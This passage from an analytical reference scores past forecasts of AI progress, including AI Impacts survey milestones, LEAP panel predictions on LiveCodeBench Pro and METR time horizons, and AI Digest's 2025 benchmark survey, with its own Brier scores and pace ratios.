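In Levermore's figures, the original dates score clearly better, which he took as mild support for the researchers' sense of timing. With interpolation they still score better, but their lead over the dates moved by a factor of 1.2 appears only in the third decimal place. The test gives some reason to think that the researchers were not consistently 1.5 times too slow, but it can't show whether they were 1.2 times too slow or too fast.

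Levermore also shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones and got 0.31. He concluded that the researchers had some idea of which areas would advance fastest. But that figure comes from a single shuffle. Under his rounding rule, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers' ordering was still better than chance, but by roughly half the margin he found.

### How much depends on one ruling

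The score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 after Levermore reversed two rulings within days of publication. He stopped counting a win at the strategy game StarCraft II as reached and started counting the ability to explain a machine's moves in a computer game, so the total number reached stayed at 10. The StarCraft item did not affect the score, because he had rounded its probability to 50%, which scores 0.25 either way. The whole change came from the item on explaining moves, whose probability he had rounded to 10%.

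Levermore ruled that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks. He later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could, but did not count it because he thought Bing had missed his February cut-off. He calculated that including the item would raise the count to 11 and the score to 0.24.

A third doubtful item is whether AI could outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without any game-specific knowledge. Respondents gave this a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its Agent57 system had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari benchmark. There are hundreds of Atari games, but the benchmark's designers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a longer list. Grace therefore reasoned that a laboratory that could master these could probably master the rest within a year. She judged the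 task more likely than not to be feasible, six years before the median date. Levermore ruled in 2023 that the milestone had not been reached.

Under his rounding rule, accepting Grace's view on Atari raises the score from 0.21 to 0.24. Counting both Atari and the essay raises it to 0.26, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. Rounding down exaggerates these increases. With interpolation, the essay alone changes the score by less than 0.01, because the researchers' dates imply a 38% chance for it instead of 10%. Atari still adds about 0.02, because the researchers considered it unlikely to happen so soon.

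### Too slow on code, too fast on games

Levermore noticed that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly. The overall score can obscure the size of this difference. The table below, also this reference's own calculation, compares the sum of the interpolated probabilities in each of three groups of milestones with Levermore's rulings.

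| Group | Milestones | Expected by early 2023 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text or code, sorting, answering questions, explaining moves | 8 | 2.2 | 6 |
| Playing games and robotics | 10 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Translation, speech, images, music, mathematics and science | 14 | 2.8 | 3 |

The totals, 10 against 9, are therefore close only because two large errors nearly cancel out. On text and code, AI systems reached almost three times as many milestones as the researchers expected. On games and robots, they reached a quarter as many as expected, or half as many if Atari counts.

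The first row of the table is the most relevant to forecasts of coding milestones, and it suggests that the researchers' forecasts were too slow. Six of its eight milestones were reached, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Large language models account for several of the six, so one unexpected advance may explain most of the excess over the forecasts. The table also groups milestones by a contrast that Levermore drew after seeing the outcomes. Only two of the eight milestones, writing Python and sorting lists, are directly about programming. Levermore counted both as reached, and the researchers' dates imply probabilities of 24% for Python and 54% for sorting.

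### The ten-year questions

The survey's ten-year period ended in roughly August 2026, so the first of the fixed-year answers have come due.

Four of the tasks concern software or the use of a computer:

- writing Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort
- learning to sort lists of numbers much longer than any in training, without being given the form of the solution
- playing a randomly selected computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play
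- beating the best human players on new levels of Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult.

The Python and sorting milestones are the easier two to resolve. Levermore counted both as reached by 2023, and a milestone stays reached once it has been met. Some readers argue that models trained on public code do not meet the strict wording of the Python milestone. A later section covers this dispute.

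The two game milestones are harder to score. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same 32 milestones in 2023 and agreed with Levermore that AI had reached neither game milestone. Those rulings are too old to settle questions that came due three years later. Levermore also attributed the lack of a winning Angry Birds system mostly to a lack of serious attempts. Under the survey's definition, that doesn't justify a "no", since a task can be feasible even if nobody attempts it.

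The definition also allows a year for building, so a laboratory that could have started in August 2026 and finished within a year would satisfy it. Even a thorough search of the public record in late 2026 therefore could not establish a "no". The table shows scores for the two games both ways. All the scores are this reference's own calculations.

| Task | Chance at ten years, fixed-probability form | Chance at ten years, fixed-year form | Outcome | Brier score, fixed-probability | Brier score, fixed-year |
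|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sorting long lists | 90% | 50% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Unfamiliar game | 50% | 25% | Unsettled | 0.25 | 0.56 if yes, 0.06 if no |
| Angry Birds | 90% | 90% | Unsettled | 0.01 if yes, 0.81 if no | 0.01 if yes, 0.81 if no |

For Angry Birds, the fixed-probability respondents gave 90% by year six, so 90% is the lowest figure consistent with their answers.

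The average score depends mostly on whether Angry Birds was feasible. In the fixed-probability form, the average is 0.13 if the game was feasible by 2026 and 0.33 if it was not. In the fixed-year form, it ranges from 0.14 to 0.47, depending on both games. The four tasks also do not reveal a bias, since the fixed-probability answers imply that 2.8 of them would be feasible and the fixed-year answers imply 2.2, while the true number is between two and four.

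The fixed-year respondents expected one success on the two programming tasks, and AI succeeded at both. This suggests their forecasts were too slow, but two independent forecasts of 50% would both come true a quarter of the time.

### Two forms, two verdicts

Respondents given the fixed-probability form gave sorting long lists a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years, compared with 50% among those given the fixed-year form. Both groups read the same task description and were randomly assigned to their forms.

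The previous section described the same gap in 2023 for human-level AI, meaning machines that outdo workers at every task. AI Impacts also found it in 2016, when respondents asked for dates gave human-level AI a 50% chance within 40 years, while those asked for the probability within 40 years said 30%. Grace and colleagues report that asking for the probability by a fixed year produced systematically later forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

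Among the 32 narrower tasks, the fixed-probability and fixed-year answers disagreed far more on tasks that seemed close. For 15 tasks, the fixed-probability median was a 50% chance at exactly ten years. The fixed-year answers for ten years averaged 42% on those tasks and were exactly 50% on five of them. For six tasks, the fixed-probability median was a 90% chance at exactly ten years: phone banking, StarCraft, beginner-level Atari play after 20 minutes of training, folding laundry, sorting lists and answering factual questions. The fixed-year medians for those six ranged from 40% to 70%.

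A likely reason is that respondents asked for the dates by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance tend to fit all three into a fairly short span, while those asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years have to spread them over half a century. Alexander's more basic explanation is that most people have no settled view on such questions and make one up when asked, so small changes in wording strongly affect their answers.

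Adding up the ten-year probabilities for all 32 tasks gives 18.4 expected milestones from the fixed-probability answers and 12.9 from the fixed-year answers. If a scorer found that 16 of the tasks were feasible by August 2026, the first figure would imply that AI researchers had expected faster progress than occurred, and the second that they had expected slower progress. Any total from 13 to 18 would produce the same contradiction. Levermore's tally had reached 11 by January 2024, when he added the essay item, so a total in that range is quite possible.

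Levermore left out the fixed-year half because none of its dates had arrived by 2023. It can be scored approximately by assuming that each task had the same chance of becoming feasible in every year. On that assumption, the fixed-year answers imply 8.3 milestones after five and a half years and have a Brier score of 0.20, against 9.2 milestones and 0.22 for the fixed-probability answers. Neither half was clearly more accurate over the shorter period. The difference is small and the assumption is crude, so this does not show that the fixed-year form is better.

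A scorer could average the two halves, as Grace and colleagues do for their headline results. The average here is about 15.7 milestones at ten years. But averaging does not remove the framing effect, and a verdict of "too slow" is only convincing if it holds for both question forms. It does for the eight text and code tasks up to 2023. The fixed-year answers imply about 1.8 milestones and the fixed-probability answers imply 2.2, while Levermore counted six.

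### Did the 2022 respondents miss what had already happened?

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reran the 2016 survey with almost identical questions. Alexander thought the 2016 forecasts were remarkably good, with six milestones arriving earlier than their median dates and six later. But in the 2022 round, he found nine milestones that arrived earlier than expected and none that arrived on time or late.

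Alexander argues that the 2022 respondents predicted future dates for things AI could already do. The AI system Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, and Alexander and the two other judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents gave that milestone a median date of 2027. They also gave 2025 for grouping images of unfamiliar objects and for the Python item, but he dates both achievements to 2021.

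The table gives his figures for the four computer tasks.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Year reached, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Sorting long lists | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Unfamiliar game | 2026 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

The charge accurately describes the medians, but they have several possible explanations. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already done it. A respondent who saw the Python item in summer 2022 may have assumed it meant something harder than what AI could already do. The rulings on which milestones had been met are also open to challenge. Grace had doubts about poker in 2020, because the World Series includes several versions of the game and Pluribus had won at only one. A future date was reasonable if a respondent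 read the milestone strictly.

Alexander anticipated the objection that these were trick questions. He pointed to five other milestones that, in his group's judgement, ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for these were five, four, five, ten and nine years. Nobody could have thought in summer 2022 that these milestones had already been met, so respondents had no reason to suspect a trick. These five forecasts are therefore much better evidence that the 2022 forecasts were too slow.

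Alexander's count has two weaknesses. One of the five misses appears to be sorting long lists, for which Levermore credited a specialised sorting algorithm, not ChatGPT. The others all depend on ChatGPT and reflect the same failure to foresee how good the next generation of chatbots would be, so they provide little more information than a single miss.

His tally is also incomplete. His table for the 2016 survey dates two milestones, transcribing speech and building a new view of a scene from a video, to 2022 and 2021 respectively, but his table for the 2022 survey lists both as not yet reached. Counting them as reached in both tables would raise the number of early arrivals for the 2022 survey from nine to eleven, because its respondents gave 2027 for both.

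A better explanation of the 2022 results may be that respondents gave the same waiting times as respondents had six years earlier. Alexander relates this to Platt's Law, the observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Repeating the old waiting times exactly would have moved every median date six years later, but the median shift was three years. The dates for sorting and the unfamiliar game moved six years later, Angry Birds four years later, and Python one year earlier. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in their later rounds, where forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks from 2016 had moved later and three had moved earlier.

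This pattern casts doubt on the 2016 success as well. A habit of saying "about ten years" will look like foresight if the breakthrough happens to come six years later, even though the same answer would be badly wrong if it came after three months. The 2022 respondents expected AI to master Angry Birds first, and Alexander reports a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to master tasks and the order in which it did.

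### Coding tasks in the later surveys

Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, led a follow-up in 2019. It is of little use for tracking forecasts over time because the team changed many of the questions.

The 2023 survey is more useful for software. Grace and colleagues kept the 32 old tasks and added seven. The new tasks include building a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tuning an open-source language model without help, finding and patching a security flaw, and replicating a machine-learning paper. Each task received about 250 estimates.

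Forecasts for the 32 tasks repeated from the previous survey moved earlier by an average of one year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Because more than a year had passed between the surveys, the average predicted wait fell by over two years, contrary to Platt's Law. The obvious explanation is the launch of ChatGPT in that interval.

Grace and colleagues reported that respondents' combined answers gave building the payment site and fine-tuning a model unaided each at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. The case that AI has already reached the milestone is stronger for fine-tuning. An agent has to download a model, prepare some data, run a training script and check the result. These are ordinary command-line steps, and the milestone's wording does not require the new model to be good at a particular task.

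A payment site is a bigger job because the agent has to build a working application from scratch, and mistakes in handling money or personal data would make it unusable. High scores on SWE-bench Verified are only indirect evidence that an agent could do this, since the benchmark's tasks are mostly short repairs to existing projects. But systems now complete nearly all of those repairs, and the feasibility rule gives a leading laboratory a year to prepare a system for this one purpose, so such an effort seems very unlikely to fail.

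Both tasks were therefore arguably feasible by October 2026, but this judgement is inferred from other tests and is more secure for fine-tuning than for the other task. If it is right, the median dates forecast in 2023 for these tasks were perhaps two years too late. Neither task should enter a tally yet, because the 2023 survey is too recent for a scorer to count its open tasks alongside the early successes.

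Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says that AI Impacts collected answers for its newest survey round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The team invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% replied. The median date for human-level AI was 2042, compared with 2047 a year earlier and 2061 in 2016. The date for the automation of every occupation was 2098.

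The move from 2061 to 2042 shows that researchers now think the earlier forecasts for human-level AI were too late. Those forecasts can't be scored yet because there is no outcome to compare them with, and the revisions could turn out to be an overreaction.

The choice of respondents may also bias these surveys, in a direction that is hard to determine. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that the surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team suspects that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its sample. Those researchers are also the most likely to know which coding tasks their systems can already do. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace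 recommends treating all the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

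## Panels of experts and superforecasters

AI Impacts invites a new set of researchers for each round of its survey, so its medians can change because different people answered. The researchers' pay also doesn't depend on their accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid both problems with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). About once a month since June 2025, it has asked the same people new questions, and it plans to continue until 2028.

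### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, or waves. A total of 339 experts gave a full set of forecasts in at least one wave: 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute gives each of the four groups equal weight, so half the weight goes to economists and policy specialists, and the "median expert" is not the median AI researcher. This matters less because the four groups gave similar forecasts. According to *Introducing LEAP*, only 7.8% of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

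The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the experts and 29 for the public.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who took part. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of participants. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these imbalances, and the results hardly changed. But reweighting only gives more influence to the laboratory employees who answered, and those who declined may think differently.

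Dropout could also weaken the panel. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts and 58 superforecasters.

### How the panel forecasts

Each survey has five or six questions. Panelists see past data on the quantity they are forecasting and usually give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part, and the institute awards extra prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. It resolves most of the questions discussed here from published data and some by asking the panel itself, a method that a later section covers.

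The headline figure for a group is the median of its members' median forecasts, which hides a lot of disagreement. When Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' individual distributions, about 49% of the total variance came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from differences between experts. A large part of the panel can therefore forecast well even when the median expert misses.

### Hard programming problems

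The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports panelists' forecasts of the best accuracy an AI model would reach on the Hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The panelists made these forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute wrote up the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

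The experts had some reason to expect slow progress. When Zheng and colleagues tested models in June 2025, the highest-rated, o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the Easy problems, 53.5% of the Medium ones and none of the Hard ones. Its contest rating of 2,116 put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. Under the usual rating formula, a contestant with that rating has about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000, and the Hard problems are rated above 3,000.

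AI models had improved a little by the time of the survey. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the four best models had each solved one of the 15 Hard problems. Each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the median forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, and the forecast of 33% for 2030 amounts to five, which is how many GPT-5.2 solved.

Fifteen problems are too few to measure a model's ability precisely. GPT-5.2's success rate on a much larger set of similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58% (the 95% interval from Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples). A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 problems about 5% of the time. If five such models took the test and their results were independent, there would be a 22% chance that at least one did so. The real chance is lower because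 models tend to fail on the same problems, but luck still contributes to the best score in any group of models.

The luck affects what we can infer about AI from the score, but not how the question resolves, because panelists were forecasting the best recorded score. Models may do worse on later problem sets, but the Forecasting Research Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher. If the outcome is 33%, the median forecast for 2026 was 19 points too low. From a starting value of one problem in 15, the pace ratio is 3.6 in percentage points and 2.4 in log-odds, so the forecast was clearly too slow. It was still better than a forecast of no change, which would have missed by 27 points.

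The commenter thought the advance was smaller than the scores suggest, because the four earlier models had not all solved the same problem. Between them they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. But the question was about the best single model, and pooling four models gives AI four attempts at each problem. The pooled figure is more useful for judging the starting score of one in 15, which it suggests understated how close the models already were to solving several of the problems.

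The forecast for 2030 looks worse than the one for 2026, because AI almost immediately reached the level that the median expert expected in five years. But a quarter of the superforecasters expected much faster progress, predicting a score of at least 60% by 2030.

### The 80% time horizon

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest time horizon that an AI model would achieve by the end of 2026 at an 80% success rate, as METR measures it. The longest horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. Panelists also gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance that a model would reach eight hours at the same success rate. The table shows the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. We calculated the doubling times for the period from 20 April to 31 December.

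| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

METR earlier estimated that time horizons double every seven months, and the experts and superforecasters continued that trend almost exactly. Recent growth has been faster, at about tenfold a year according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised estimates. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to about 7.5 hours by the end of December. The commentary also predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A panelist who accepted that argument could reasonably prefer the older trend.

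On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median, and 18 minutes below the experts' and 24 minutes below the superforecasters', with almost eight months of the year left. METR's figures jump whenever it tests a new leading model, so the increase from 1.5 hours doesn't mean that AI improved that much in three weeks. But the forecasts are now unlikely to prove too high. The experts' median will be exactly right only if the record rises by 10% between 8 May and the end of the year. If the record doubles every seven months, it will reach 6.7 hours by then.

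The deadline is 31 December 2026, so the 8 May figure is only a lower limit on the outcome. It may also have influenced some of the forecasts, because panelists who answered in the last few days could have seen it.

Traders on the prediction market Manifold were more confident of rapid progress before the survey began. On 19 April, traders in *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* gave an 86% chance that METR would report an 80% horizon of at least three hours during 2026. The public's median of three hours implies a probability of about 50% for the same event. The Mythos result met the market's condition, so the traders' Brier score is 0.02 and the public's is 0.25. The experts' median was higher than three hours, so their probability must have been above 50%.

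The dates for an eight-hour horizon imply a sharp slowdown. The experts' forecasts rise from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours during 2030, or one doubling every 2.4 to 3.2 years. They seem to have expected the seven-month doubling trend to hold until the end of 2026 and growth to almost stop after that. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling every 10 to 20 months after 2026. On the seven-month trend, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027, even from the starting value of 1.5 hours.

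Panelists may have had doubts about the measurement as well as about AI. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR needs longer ones as AI improves. A forecaster who thought METR might be slow to build them or give up on the measure would choose a later date.

### The 2022 tournament

LEAP's record is short, but the same institute ran an earlier project with more outcomes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. None of the four AI outcomes it highlights involved coding, so they serve here only as a comparison.

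Three of the four were benchmark scores: MATH, competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

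| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the probability of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 based on the experts' forecasts and 3 in 100,000 based on the superforecasters'. But the outcomes are far from independent, because better language models account for all of them. Their joint probability could therefore be higher, up to the probability of the least likely outcome, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. This is fairly strong evidence that the superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, and weaker evidence that the experts did.

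Despite the gap on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The experts' larger errors on climate questions help explain why. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were further off. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts' better forecasts may therefore reflect optimism about their field more than knowledge of it.

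Individual participants in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

These comparisons cover all 38 questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule does well on such questions but badly on AI benchmarks, where scores keep rising, so the result doesn't show that AI specialists would do better to predict no change. It still suggests that a scorer should compare LEAP's medians with a trend fixed in advance.

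### Are superforecasters still slower?

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, and the superforecasters again gave lower probabilities of fast progress. The main question was whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. Progress was measured by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. To count as three times as fast, effective compute must grow by as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

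The gap between the two groups almost closed when participants assumed that AI systems could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. Much of their disagreement was apparently about whether AI would be able to do such projects.

Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, affected the forecasts much less, because many participants already expected AI to saturate that benchmark by 2027. One participant thought an average score of 1.4, roughly that of the best humans, was very likely, and another gave it a probability of 50% or more. METR considers all these results only suggestive because the sample was small. Some of the experts also qualified through experience in forecasting AI rather than technical work, so the group was not typical of AI researchers.

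By spring 2026 the superforecasters on LEAP had caught up with the experts, at least on time horizons. Their median for the end of 2026 was slightly higher than the experts', and their date for an eight-hour horizon was two years earlier. They had also raised their estimates of AI's overall impact more than the experts had. In LEAP's first and eighth waves, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

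According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. Here it rules out a change in who answered as an explanation for the shift. The revisions still aren't evidence of accuracy, because nobody will know AI's impact in 2040 for many years.

### From a few items to a general bias

The institute concludes from the LiveCodeBench Pro result that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" AI progress, and cites the 2022 tournament in support. The conclusion is right for LiveCodeBench Pro, but LEAP's two coding items are weak evidence of a general tendency. The expert median has so far proved too slow on only one of them. Even if it proves too slow on both, an unbiased panel would have had a 25% chance of that result if its errors on the two items were independent, and a 33%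 chance if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

The items also attracted attention partly because the scores had moved. Both questions stay open until the end of 2026, and because of censoring, the only possible verdict before then is that a forecast was too slow.

The choice of benchmark adds to the problem, because question writers tend to choose tests with low scores, where there is more left to forecast than on a test near 100%. If the best model has solved one of a test's 15 problems and the forecast is two, the forecast can be too high by only one problem but too low by as many as 13. Forecasts on such tests can therefore be far too low on average even if half of the outcomes fall below the median forecasts. Counting how often outcomes exceed the median forecast avoids this distortion.

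Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts in the 2025 survey, which the next section examines, were close to the outcome on four of five benchmarks, all but Cybench. Together, the survey and the tournament suggest that forecasters have sometimes badly underestimated AI, and that their errors vary greatly in size between benchmarks and years.

LEAP could eventually provide a much better test, because its panelists give percentiles, which scorers can check for bias over many questions. Some questions came due at the end of 2025, but the institute does not appear to have published an accuracy report on them. Its existing report covers the 2022 tournament.

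Detecting bias in the panel's forecasts would require many outcomes. If results exceeded the panel's medians three-quarters of the time instead of half, a scorer would need about 30 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that bias at the 5% significance level. Eight waves of five or six questions make 40 to 48, but many concern investment, jobs or the use of AI rather than its capabilities, and many cover only 2030 or 2040. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, so a scorer would probably need well over 30 questions about AI capabilities.

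## The 2025 open survey on coding, security and computer-use benchmarks

Every benchmark question in AI Digest's survey for 2025 has now resolved, so the survey can be scored more fully than the LEAP panel. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, the organisers wanted to record people's expectations amid a dispute over whether AI progress was about to stall. Five questions were about the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2025, and the others were about OpenAI's risk ratings, AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology.

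### Who answered

AI Digest promoted the survey through its own posts and newsletter. Binksmith and colleagues mention that Ajeya Cotra and a few other well-known AI researchers also shared their forecasts, so some of those researchers' followers may have taken part. Just before the deadline, Jonas_'s *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday* invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to take part and to pass the link on to "AI public intellectuals or discourse influencers".

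The respondents expected rapid progress in AI, as people who follow these channels tend to. Epoch AI reports that half of them expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The median forecast among researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 was 2042. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since AI Digest asked only about cognitive tasks and AI Impacts asked about all tasks. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction.

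About 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but only roughly 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it. Epoch AI thinks the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world, so they should have been the group most likely to forecast too much progress for 2025.

### The results

The table compares the median forecasts with the outcomes. The starting values are the best scores Epoch AI lists for the time of the survey, before OpenAI announced o3. A pace ratio above 1 means progress was faster than forecast.

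| Benchmark | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |

On FrontierMath, the median was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%.

All five median forecasts were much closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change would have been. On Cybench, where respondents did worst, the median missed by 20 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 47.

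Four of the five outcomes were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. This is weak evidence that respondents underestimated progress, because five independent, unbiased forecasts would split at least that unevenly, in one direction or the other, about 38% of the time. The geometric mean of the four pace ratios in the table is 1.18, or 1.04 without Cybench, so most of the apparent bias comes from that one benchmark.

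The respondents were unusually bullish, yet their forecasts were about right or slightly too slow. Most other people would presumably have given lower forecasts and been less accurate, although nobody asked a representative sample the same questions.

### Cybench

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Epoch AI found two main reasons among those whose Cybench forecasts were too low. Some called the tasks very hard and did not extrapolate the recent trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because a model that does well at hacking exercises would bring its developer more scrutiny.

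According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's blog, the 82% outcome is the score Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of 39 exercises. Cybench has 40, but Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of them. With the missing exercise, the score would have been either 80% or 82.5%, so the omission hardly affects the forecast error.

The survey form also listed an outdated best score, 35% by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Binksmith and colleagues did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already recorded 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, their median would have been 72%, and the miss would have been half as large.

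Using the correct starting value raises the pace ratio from 1.74 to 2.18. The lower ratio is fairer for judging the respondents, who were working from the figure on the form, but the higher one better shows how much faster AI improved than the published forecast implied.

Signs that the forecast was too low appeared within months. o1 had scored 23% on OpenAI's own set of professional-level hacking exercises. By May 2025, o3 had scored 58% and Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports, had scored 70%. Binksmith and colleagues therefore expected both to do considerably better than o1 on Cybench, although nobody had published a Cybench result for either.

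### SWE-bench Verified

Respondents who forecast high scores on SWE-bench Verified had sensible reasons. They argued that software repair suits reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also noted that AI companies train specifically for this benchmark and that Anthropic often puts it first when announcing a model. Some started from o3's score of about 72% and argued that once benchmark scores start to climb steeply, they tend to approach the maximum quickly. They therefore forecast scores close to 90%, where they expected progress to level off.

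For the first few months, the median forecast looked about right. By 8 May 2025, just over a third of the way through the year, the best accepted score had risen from 62% to 70%, which was 8 of the 26 points that respondents expected for the year. The score rose by only 11 more points in the remaining eight months.

Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling, since it agreed with the respondents' arguments. It doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down to 80%, because other analyses put the share of faulty tasks at 5% to 10%. (OpenAI has since reported more serious flaws, which a later section covers.) Epoch AI also found that 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one of the many models it had tested. The median forecast therefore required a single model, with one attempt at each task, to solve slightly more than all of those models had solved between them.

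Scores above 87% were still possible, however. In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled its test set-up, including the software that lets a model use tools and the limit on how much text a model may process. Scores improved significantly when it reran key models, so some of the earlier failures were due to the test conditions.

Respondents who expected a score of 88% by 31 December 2025 were two to eight months too early. OpenAI still gave 80.9% as the best score in February 2026, and Vals AI listed a model at 97.0% by 1 September, so a model must have passed 88% between those dates. Counting from the end of 2024, the rise to 88% took 14 to 20 months instead of the expected 12.

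### OSWorld and RE-Bench

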